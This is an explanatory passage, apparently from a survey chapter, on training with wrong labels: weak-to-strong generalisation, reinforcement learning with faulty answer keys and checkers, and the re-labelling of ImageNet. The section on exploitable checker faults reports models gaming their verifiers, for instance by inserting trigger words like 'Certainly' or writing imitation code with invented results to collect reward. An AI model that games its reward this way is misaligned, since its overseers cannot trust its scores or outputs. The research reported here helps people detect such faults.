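Even for glass blur, the worst case, the student was less than two percentage points behind the teacher. It fell further short of the accuracy it could reach with correct labels. On images with Gaussian noise, it scored just under 5% with AlexNet's labels but could reach 40% with correct ones.

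A high rate of wrong labels alone does not explain this result, since networks can learn to recognize digits even when most labels are random. A teacher's errors are more consistent than random ones, so the student can learn them as patterns. For example, if AlexNet mistakes noisy photographs of dogs for rugs, the student can learn to make the same mistake.

Jeon and colleagues proposed a remedy called RAVEN, which uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. They noticed that teachers that differed only in their random starting points had similar accuracy on familiar data but varied much more on unfamiliar data, so choosing the right teacher matters more there. RAVEN works in two stages:

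1. The student trains only on examples that all the teachers label the same way, and every teacher has equal weight.
2. The student trains on all the examples, using a weighted average of the teachers' predictions as the label. After each small batch of examples, the method updates both the student and the weights to reduce the difference between the student's predictions and the weighted average.

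The method gives more weight to teachers whose labels the student assigns higher probability. If the student gives an average probability of 0.8 to teacher A's labels and 0.2 to teacher B's, the cross-entropy losses are roughly 0.22 and 1.61, so giving A more weight lowers the total loss. The first stage is meant to stop the method from lowering the loss by favouring whichever teacher's labels happen to resemble an untrained student's poor predictions.

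The team tested RAVEN on three datasets from WILDS: iWildCam, Camelyon17 and the satellite images in FMoW. The teachers were versions of AlexNet trained on images from some cameras, hospitals or years, and they labelled images from others.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student, one teacher | Student, three teachers with equal weights | Student, RAVEN with three teachers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
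| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

The average gap recovered rose from 10.4% with equal weights to 16.1%. The paper describes this relative increase as a 55% improvement, but most of the gap remained. On ImageNet-C, RAVEN's student beat the teacher on 17 of the 19 corruption types, often by less than a percentage point.

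The gains were larger on some text tasks. In one, a small Llama model was trained on some people's Amazon reviews, then labelled other people's reviews to train a larger Llama model. RAVEN recovered 75% of the gap, compared with 11% for a single teacher. But the gap was only four percentage points, so small changes in accuracy greatly change the percentage recovered. On medical exam questions, the teacher scored 25.7% and the ceiling was 27.6%, so RAVEN's gain of 0.8 points counted as a recovery of more than 40%.

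RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although it had no correct labels. Jeon and colleagues explain this by assuming that the teachers' combined predictions resemble those of the best teacher. This assumption fails if most teachers make the same mistake, just as agreement between rules is misleading when one is a copy of another. The teachers in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators may differ in other ways. RAVEN also beat the other methods when the teachers had different designs or training data.

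Weak labels can also change their meaning between settings. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) calls this supervision drift and defines it as a change in the probability of a weak label given the input. For example, if doctors at a second hospital routinely write "no hernia" in their reports, the hernia rule will make far more errors there, even if the films are the same.

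Shoeibi and colleagues studied the problem in experiments that switch off genes in human cells. Their weak label for each gene transcript was the change in its activity between day 2 and day 7 in one type of cell. They then trained linear and tree-based models to predict this label from the transcript's activity. For a linear model trained and tested on day 2 data, the rank correlation between predictions and labels was 0.44, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. It was 0.40 when the training data came from a different type of cell, but only 0.01 when a model trained on day 2 data was tested on day 7 data. Part of this drop may come from how the team built the labels. Because the label is day 7 activity minus day 2 activity, it tends to fall as day 2 activity rises and to rise with day 7 activity, so the relationship can reverse between the two days. The team reports that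 the pattern persisted when they recomputed the labels from outside data.

### When a student corrects its teacher

Much of the theory of weak-to-strong generalisation concerns linear models or random feature regression, the simplified network from the section on regression. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a student inherits the teacher errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. Their simplest result applies to linear students that find the best possible fit to the weak labels, measured by squared error:

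student error = error with correct labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent.

Suppose the student would have no error with correct labels. One teacher has an error of 5, of which the student can represent only 1. Another has an error of 2, all of which the student can represent. The student ends with an error of 1 if it learns from the first teacher and 2 if it learns from the second, so the less accurate teacher is the better choice.

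A large student can often represent nearly all of its teacher's errors, but it can still avoid them if it learns the correct patterns first and training then stops. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated that when a narrow network teaches a very wide one, a well-chosen stopping time can reduce the student's error to roughly the square of the teacher's. Without early stopping, the student reproduces the teacher.

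An example shows where the square comes from. Suppose the correct function has a squared size of 1 and the teacher's error is 0.1. The teacher is the best fit that its few hidden units allow, so its predictions equal 0.9 times the correct function plus an unrelated remainder with a squared size of 0.09. The missing tenth of the correct function contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the remainder contributes 0.09. If the student learns the correct function quickly and the remainder slowly, training can stop before it learns much of the remainder, leaving an error close to 0.01, the square of the teacher's error. The student cannot do better than this because it cannot tell from the teacher's labels that 0.9 should have been 1.

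Oliveira and Paquette's result for ReLU networks depends on an unproved assumption about how closely their formulas describe random networks, but their simulations agree well with the formulas. The improvement can be smaller when the correct function mixes simple and complex patterns, because each kind of pattern needs training to stop at a different time.

Written rules often make errors that early stopping cannot filter out. A single keyword is one of the easiest patterns to learn, so a network may learn a keyword rule's mistakes before the harder patterns that would correct them. This would explain why the networks in Zhu's study fitted wrong weak labels so quickly.

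A student can also correct a teacher that has fitted too much noise. Moniri and Hassani studied this in ridge regression. In their model, the teacher's best penalty is the variance of the label noise times the number of features per training example. With a noise variance of 0.1 and two examples per feature, the best penalty is 0.05. If the teacher's penalty is below 0.05, a student with a suitable penalty of its own can often do better by shrinking the teacher's coefficients further. A student of the same kind can never beat a teacher whose penalty is 0.05 or more.

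Moniri and Hassani found two other ways for a student to outperform its teacher. The student's penalty may suit the task better, for example by shrinking unimportant coefficients more than important ones. Or pretraining may have given the student information about the hard part of the task that the teacher cannot learn, and the student can keep this information while learning the easy part from the teacher. The second possibility seems closest to the experiment with GPT-2 and GPT-4.

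Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a student's error cannot fall at a faster rate than its teacher's as data grows if the teacher is optimally tuned. With a poorly tuned teacher, the student can sometimes reach the best possible rate, even if the teacher's own error never falls to zero. The proof does not contradict Oliveira and Paquette's result, because their teacher has unlimited data but too few hidden units, so a wider teacher would have done better.

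A student model that closely imitates its teacher can't be much better or much worse than it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the two models' errors differ by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A similar limit applies to calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher will be overconfident too.

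A developer cannot tell from any of this which teacher to use, because the choice depends on errors that can't be seen without correct labels. Li and Cai constructed two cases in which the inputs and the two teachers' labels are the same but the correct answers differ. In the first case, a student trained by the first teacher has an error of 4.25, compared with 3.25 for that teacher. In the second case, the student's error is 8.25 and the same teacher's is 11.25. The best weights for the two teachers are 5/8 and 3/8 in the first case and the reverse in the second. Any method that uses only the inputs and the weak labels, including RAVEN, would have to choose the same weights in both cases.

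A few clean labels can be enough to make the choice. Li and Cai proved that the number needed depends on how many teachers there are and how their students' predictions differ, and does not grow with the size of the student's representation. With three teachers, the developer needs to estimate at most two unknown quantities.

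## Wrong answer keys in the training of language models

In weak-to-strong training, the student learns to reproduce its teacher's labels. Language models learn to solve mathematics and programming problems partly through a different method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own answers, a program marks them against an answer key, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Because the model never trains on the key itself, a wrong entry affects it somewhat differently from a wrong label on a photograph.

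### From marks to training

Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, usually 8 or 16. A checker, also called a verifier, gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. For code, the checker runs tests instead. Each answer then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

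Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and the model writes 12 twice, 15 three times and three other numbers once each. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each 12 has an advantage of 1.73 and every other answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

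The reward can be wrong because the reference answer or the checker is wrong. Rejecting a right answer is a false negative, and rewarding a wrong one is a false positive. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were all equivalent to the reference.

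### Random flips

Suppose each reward flips at random with probability e. A right answer then has an expected reward of 1 − e and a wrong one has e, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. With e = 0.3, the gap is 0.4. As long as e is below 0.5, right answers still earn more on average, so training should go in the right direction, but more slowly. If false positives and false negatives have different rates, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two rates.

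Dividing by the standard deviation can weaken the signal further on hard problems. In a large group where half the answers are right, flips with e = 0.3 reduce the difference in advantage between right and wrong answers from 2 to 0.8, the expected 40% of its original value. If only one answer in 20 is right, the difference falls from 4.6 to about 0.9, less than a fifth of its original value, because the flips greatly increase the standard deviation of rewards that were nearly all zero.

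### Fixed wrong answers

A wrong entry in the key stays the same each time the model is trained on the problem. In the example above, if the key lists 15, each 15 has an advantage of 1.29 and each 12 has −0.77, so training makes the correct answer, 12, less likely. If the key lists 40 and the model never outputs 40, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the first kind of error active and the second inactive.

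They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 800 mathematics problems with both kinds. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge, which differ from the training data. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on the mathematics tests and 27.7% on the other three.

| Wrong keys | Inactive, mathematics | Active, mathematics | Inactive, other subjects | Active, other subjects |
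|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

With 50% of the keys wrong, active errors did hardly more harm than inactive ones in mathematics, so most of the harm there seems to come from having fewer correct keys. In the other subjects, active errors did clearly more harm. They may have been more harmful than the errors in a real key, because the team replaced each correct answer with a wrong one the model was producing at the time. A wrong answer in a real key stays the same, so it becomes inactive if the model stops producing it.

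Early in training, the model's most frequent answer became more accurate even on problems with wrong keys. Yang and colleagues attribute this to shared parameters, because learning to solve one problem can help the model solve another. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind. Image classifiers trained on wrong labels often follow a similar course.

### Gains from random rewards

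In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. When trained with an answer key that supposedly contained only wrong answers, it scored within five points of the model trained on correct ones.

Random rewards give right and wrong answers the same expected reward, so the model must have gained from something other than the information in the rewards. One possible cause is clipping, which limits how far each update can change the probability of a piece of text. Shao and colleagues argued that clipping strengthens tendencies the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps this model with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random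 rewards mainly makes the model's output less varied and does not extract information from the rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames leaked test questions instead. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that this kind of training activates memorised answers. It counts questions as leaked if the model gets them wrong before training and right afterwards. This weakens the evidence, because the model could have learned to solve some of them.

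The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and Llama models improved little or got worse. Both results fit the leak explanation, but Gupta and Joshi note that later work found gains in some models outside the Qwen family, and consider the cause an open question. Whatever the cause, a higher score on an old test does not show that a model has learned from bad rewards.

Lv and colleagues, also in 2025, found that a general-purpose Qwen model's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% after training with the rewards inverted for 40% of the questions. With all rewards correct, it reached 75.9%. The 60% of questions with correct rewards are enough to explain the gain. When half the rewards were inverted, the model did not learn, as the formula predicts, but the formula does not account for the collapse of Llama 3.1 8B at 30%.

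### Correct answers in the wrong key

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined the key used by Shao and colleagues, which consisted of answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked as wrong. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some had been marked wrong because the problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one, and others because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

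To clean the dataset, the team used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and had GPT-5 judge the remaining cases. People then checked 100 of the final decisions and found no mistakes. The process removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems paired with wrong answers.

After training on this stricter set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. The model trained on wrong answers still beat the untrained one with a single attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems with several. Its single-attempt gain could therefore come from learning the answer format rather than any new mathematics.

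The model learned the wrong answers easily because it had produced them itself. Its average reward in training was 149% higher with the wrong answer key than with the correct one, and its answers became shorter.

Training with random whole numbers as reference answers did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This is surprising because the model should rarely write the number in the key, so such errors ought to be inactive. One possible reason is that normalisation gives an answer an advantage of about 3.9 when it is the only one in a group of 16 to match the key, so a few accidental matches could have a large effect.

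Zhu and Kang also tested natural human errors, using BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They checked 600 training examples and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The test queries had been corrected separately, so errors in the test cannot explain the difference. But the corrected set had 600 right answers and the original only 228, so the difference could come from the harm done by wrong answers, the benefit of having more correct ones, or both.

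### Two more favourable results

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests. In their main experiment, each time the model attempted a problem, they inverted the test results for its whole group of answers with a fixed probability (the flip rate). At flip rates up to 20%, the average share of tests passed on new problems late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached without noise. At 30%, it was two points lower. The best scores during training were about 8 points lower at 40% and 30 points lower at 50%. The small losses are uncertain because there were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting. At a flip rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

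Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If a fraction e of groups is flipped, the average advantage is therefore 1 − 2e times the correct one. This noise is unusually mild. Training without noise gave a final score of 88.4%, and flipping 10% of groups gave 88.3%. Flipping 10% of individual answers gave 86.3%, and flipping individual test results gave 85.2%.

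Groups in which every answer deserves the same reward may explain the difference. Inverting all the rewards in such a group leaves them equal, so the model learns nothing false. If each of 16 rewards is instead flipped independently with probability 10%, about 81% of these groups will contain at least one flip, and the model will learn from a difference in reward between answers that deserve the same one.

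In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. They replaced part of the answer key with fixed wrong answers, using each model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, performance stayed close to the clean level with up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models still improved with 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science, but their results on graph problems deteriorated at 50% and above. Llama models' results in mathematics and science also deteriorated at 50% and above.

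Llama's training reward in mathematics was almost the same at every noise rate, which suggests that it memorised whatever the key contained. Its written reasoning often failed to support its final answer, even when that answer was correct. Rahman and colleagues then trained a small Llama model further on mathematical text and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, after which it could learn from a key with 70% wrong answers. This result supports their view that prior training, rather than model family, determines whether a model can learn from a key with many wrong answers.

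### How far the studies disagree

The table compares the main experiments. The number of passes is how many times training went through the set of problems. For the last two rows, it is estimated from the batch sizes.

| Study | Models | Errors | Passes | Loss compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Model's own wrong answers, rechecked | 3 | 1.5 points at 10%, 9.8 points at 100% |
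| Zhu and Kang, database queries | Five models, 32 to 685 billion parameters | Human errors, 62% | 10 | 5.7 to 12.1 points |
| Plesner and colleagues, code | Qwen3 8B | Whole groups inverted afresh each time | 33 | Under 1 point up to 20%, 2 points at 30% |
| Rahman and colleagues, three subjects | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Model's most frequent wrong answer | 15 | Small up to 30% in most settings |

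Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the noise rate. The 8 to 10 point loss in mathematics came from training on a key with no correct answers, and the human errors affected 62% of the queries. Neither result contradicts a small loss at 20% or 30% noise. Zhu and Kang themselves measured a loss of only 1.5 points at 10% noise.

The type of noise explains most of the remaining difference from the programming study. Over 33 passes with a flip rate of 30%, the model would receive the correct rewards for a typical problem about 23 times and inverted ones about 10 times. These errors average out, as they do when training flips a new set of image labels at every step, whereas a wrong reference answer gives the wrong reward every time. Zhu and Kang object similarly to the random flips in the study by Lv and colleagues, because a real checker normally gives the same answer the same mark.

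Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sides by separating random flips from wrong answers that follow the model's own mistakes. But Rahman and colleagues used the second kind and still found little harm with 30% wrong answers, whereas Zhu and Kang reported measurable losses at 20% to 30% and no safe threshold. Model family cannot explain the disagreement, because both teams trained Qwen2.5-Math models. Training length cannot explain it either, because Rahman and colleagues repeated the wrong answers more often.

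Two differences in the data may matter. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so the problems with correct keys were likely to provide a useful signal. They also took their wrong answers from the model, as Shao and colleagues had done, and some of these supposedly wrong answers may have been correct. If a sixth were correct, a stated noise rate of 30% would actually be 25%. The remaining disagreement is probably a few points, and no experiment has yet compared the two datasets under the same conditions.

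### Errors that a model can exploit

A model can exploit a fault in the checker on every problem, whereas a wrong reference answer affects only one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums with decimals and added faults to a perfect checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A fault that rejected correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

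False positives were more dangerous. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model could add "Certainly" to a sound calculation, but "python" led it to write imitation code followed by an invented result. A low initial error rate doesn't show that a checker is safe, because the trigger word can be rare at first and become more common in training once the model finds it.

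A similar problem may have occurred in the programming study when a language model replaced the tests as the checker. The final score was 86.9% with a 30-billion-parameter checker. With a 4-billion-parameter checker, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the checker kept rising.

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is only a rough guide to how well it will train a model. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), language models graded answers to medical, legal and financial questions against lists of criteria. Cheap graders often trained models nearly as well as the best grader tested. On the medical questions, one grader agreed with the reference judges more than another did, but the model it trained scored lower (0.37 compared with 0.46). Qwen3 8B failed when it graded its own answers, although it agreed fairly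 well with the reference judges (an F1 score of about 0.76).

### Correcting for a noisy key

A developer who knows the error rates can rescale the rewards. With random flips at e = 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes (1 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.75 and a reward of 0 becomes (0 − 0.3)/0.4 = −0.75. The expected reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as it would be without noise. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this change, so the published methods apply their corrections after normalising. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points in one study with real checkers and up to 6.7 points in another.

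Rescaling cannot repair a fixed wrong answer, because training rewards that answer every time the problem appears. Zhu and Kang tested one such correction, which they gave the true noise rate, and four other modified training methods. When half the answers in the key were wrong, none of the methods beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the tests, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training with a correct key.

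Yang and colleagues' method, Online Label Refinement, changes the key instead. It tracks the model's most frequent answer to each problem. If that answer stays the same and its share keeps rising, the method replaces the recorded answer with it. With half the keys wrong, the average mathematics score rose from 35.5% to 41.9% for active errors and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive ones. With 90% active errors, the score was only 25.1%, about the same as before training. The method relies on the model's most frequent answer usually being right, so it could reinforce a mistake that the model makes consistently.

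A standard remedy from image classification treats examples with a low loss as correctly labelled and trains mainly on those. It failed in the same tests, cutting the mathematics score from 35.5% to 18.1% when half the keys were wrong in the active way. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all the answers in a group received the same reward, so the method selects problems from which the model can learn little.

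False negatives are easier to reduce, because a second checker can review the answers that the first one rejects. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, using a small language model as the second checker added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. A second checker can't help when the reference answer is wrong. For the database queries, Zhu and Kang had one person propose each correction and another check it independently, repeating this until the second person agreed.

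## Re-labelling ImageNet with people and models

Unlike wrong training labels, which change what a model learns, wrong test labels only distort developers' view of the model. Correct predictions are sometimes scored as mistakes, and predictions that repeat an annotator's error are scored as correct.

### How wrong test labels can reverse a ranking

If a share ε of the test labels is wrong, a model's measured accuracy is

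(1 − ε) × a + ε × c,

where a is its accuracy on the correctly labelled images and c is the share of the wrong labels that it reproduces.

Suppose 12% of the test labels are wrong. Model A is right on 95% of images, whether or not their labels are correct, and never reproduces a wrong label. It scores 0.88 × 95%, or 83.6%. Model B is right on 94% of the correctly labelled images and reproduces half of the wrong labels, so it scores 0.88 × 94% + 0.12 × 50%, or 88.7%. Model B's true accuracy is also at most 88.7%, which it reaches only if it is right on the other half of the mislabelled images. Model A is therefore at least 6 points more accurate but scores 5 points lower on the test.

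Model B would need to reproduce only about 7% of the wrong labels to overtake model A. Uniform label noise would rarely cause this, because a model choosing among 1,000 classes would match a random wrong label about once in 1,000 times. Human label noise is more dangerous, since a network can learn the annotators' habits from the training set and repeat them on the test set.

### Errors in ten test sets

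*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first broad count of label errors, covering ten datasets of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels to which a trained network gave a low probability, and five Mechanical Turk workers judged each flagged example. In the two largest datasets, they judged only a sample of the flagged examples. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

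"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" examined ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use as the test set because the official test labels are secret. Workers confirmed 2,916 errors among the images that a program had flagged, or 5.8% of the validation set. Experts then reviewed a sample of the unflagged images and judged 16% of their labels wrong, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%. But for more than half of the errors in that sample, both the original label and the network's suggestion were right. Without such images, the estimate would be roughly 9%.

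Removing the errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 networks. But on the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a different label, switching to the corrected labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn more of the annotators' systematic mistakes. Their method may have exaggerated the effect, because they used a ResNet-50 to flag the images and propose the new labels, which favours networks that make similar predictions. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to 2nd.

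### Why ImageNet is hard to correct

Many of the errors go back to the original labelling process, which *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes. Workers saw an image with a proposed label and only had to confirm that the object was there. They did not see the other possible labels, so many tigers ended up in the class "tiger cat", which was meant for striped domestic cats.

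Some errors also take an expert to spot. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, asked specialists to check 13,450 photographs of wild animals in the validation set. They found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong, including 7% of those for birds and 27% of those for reptiles. Almost every photograph labelled as a black-footed ferret, an endangered species, shows a pet ferret.

In other cases, whether a label is wrong depends on how the class is defined. All the validation images labelled "canoe" show kayaks, so renaming the class to "kayak" would make their labels correct. When Kisel and colleagues made that change, the accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, rose from 48% to 100% on this class. But most of the training images do show canoes, so the new name would not suit them. Earlier correction projects resolved such questions differently from one another, and gave identical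 labels to only about 58% of the images that more than one of them had checked.

### How the team re-labelled 50,000 images

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, published new labels for the whole validation set. They recruited seven annotators without specialist training in subjects such as wildlife, and worked as follows:

1. The annotators practised on deliberately difficult classes until their work met a set standard.
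2. The team sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that an annotator could learn to distinguish a few similar ones at a time.
3. Before labelling a group, the annotator studied its images and wrote a definition of each class, with a new name if the old one was misleading. The class "ear, spike, capitulum", for example, mostly shows corn.
4. For each image, a detection model called OWLv2 proposed up to five boxes around objects, and OpenCLIP listed the 20 likeliest classes with example photographs. The annotator could accept, change or ignore these suggestions, and gave each object a box and a label.
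5. The team gave some images to several annotators without telling them, compared the results, and revised the guidelines as problems appeared. Annotators at first labelled every object they could find, including some only a few dozen pixels across. The team later limited the task to objects that people notice immediately.
6. In a second pass, annotators revisit the images with the final guidelines and with suggestions from multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. This pass was still under way at publication, but the team expected only minor changes.

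### What the new labels show

The original label was wrong for about 12% of the images. Of all images, 4,150 (8.3%) show a different ImageNet class from the recorded one, and 1,886 (3.8%) show none. A third of all images have several valid labels (33.3%), usually including the original one. Earlier projects estimated this share at between 11% and 22%, but it depends heavily on how thoroughly annotators search each image.

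Volkov and colleagues then retested ten models, excluding images with no valid label and counting any valid label as correct for the rest. The last two columns of the table below cover only images with a single valid label.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Where the original label was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (multimodal language model) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
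| Qwen3-VL (multimodal language model) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP2-g (image-and-text model) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 87.1% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |

The team concludes that models that depend less on ImageNet's training labels are more sensitive to the quality of the test labels. The gains do not come only from fixing wrong labels, because accepting several answers also raises scores. But the last two columns support the conclusion, since EVA-02 was the most accurate of the ten models where the original label was right and the least accurate where it was wrong.

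EVA-02's score barely changed because two large effects almost cancelled out. The published figures imply that it had reproduced at least 1,370 of the 4,150 wrong labels, or about a third. It lost credit for those images but gained slightly more for correct predictions that had counted as mistakes under the original labels. In this respect it resembles model B in the example, although it remained the most accurate model. The new labels changed the ranking only in the middle, where EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth.

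The ranking of models reversed more clearly on a small set of images with expert labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested models on 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets, about 30% of which had wrong labels. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64% to 84%, overtaking EVA-02's, which rose from 74% to 81%. These four classes are among the worst-labelled in ImageNet, so such reversals are probably rare elsewhere.

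Volkov and colleagues also used the new boxes to test how much models depend on an object's surroundings. When they cropped the images tightly around each of 96,051 boxes, EVA-02's accuracy fell to 58.0%, slightly below the 59.7% of Gemma 4, a multimodal language model that had been 16 points behind on full images. One likely reason is that EVA-02 was trained on whole photographs, so the small crops differed more from its training data.

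### Errors in tests derived from ImageNet

Several tests of robustness to distribution shift use ImageNet's classes with new images. To estimate how many of the labels in these tests are wrong, Volkov and colleagues selected the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g predicted the same class and counted how often that prediction conflicted with the recorded label. They did the same on ImageNet with the new labels.

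| Derived test | Conflicts in the derived test | Conflicts in re-labelled ImageNet, same classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 14.8% | 2.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.4% | 4.7% |

They treat the ImageNet figure as the rate at which the two models make the same mistake, and attribute any excess over it to wrong labels. On ImageNetV2, the excess is 6.4% of the 6,801 images on which the models agreed, or at least 436 wrong labels. These could explain at most 4.4 of the 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy that models lost on ImageNetV2.

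Volkov and colleagues conclude that the derived tests amplify ImageNet's errors, with error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high. Their comparison does not support this, because it uses uncorrected labels for the derived tests but corrected labels for ImageNet. A fair comparison would use ImageNet's original labels, about 12% of which were wrong.

Even the minimum counts depend on the assumption that the two models share mistakes equally often on every test. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that networks tend to misclassify. The derived tests also accept only one answer per image, so some conflicts may involve a second object that the models named correctly. The derived tests very likely contain wrong labels because they inherit ImageNet's confusing classes, but people would need to check the images to find out how many.

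### Do people and models together do better than either alone?

Volkov and colleagues argue that labels are better when people decide them with the help of models' suggestions than when people or models work alone. Part of their evidence comes from the 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues, which covered an earlier round of re-labelling for 625 classes. In that round, annotators replaced the original label on 2,972 images. GPT-4o gave a valid answer that differed from the annotators' on about 1,500 of these.

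Annotators then looked at the images again, alongside four anonymous suggestions in random order: GPT-4o's answer, the first-round label, the original label and a SigLIP 2 prediction. The table shows their decisions on the disputed images.

| Decision | One label in the first round | Several labels in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the label | 52.6% | 49.5% |
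| Kept at least part of the first-round label, without GPT-4o's answer | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Chose something else | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The annotators and GPT-4o each missed correct labels that the other found, which is a good reason to consult both. But the disputed images make up less than 5% of the 31,250 in that round, and the researchers selected them because the two sources disagreed. An acceptance rate of one half on these images is weak evidence about the rest, where people and GPT-4o may have made the same mistakes.

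The study also had no comparison group. Annotators might have corrected many of the same labels on a second look without any suggestions, especially where the first label was careless. The first round did not measure what people can do alone either, because annotators saw a model's 20 most likely classes from the start.

The larger problem is that no independent source established the correct answers. The people who made the final decisions had seen the models' suggestions, so their decisions are not a fair test of whether the suggestions helped. Agreement between annotators does not solve this, because they all used the same table of definitions. As Volkov and colleagues acknowledge, a wrong definition would affect every image in the class it defines.

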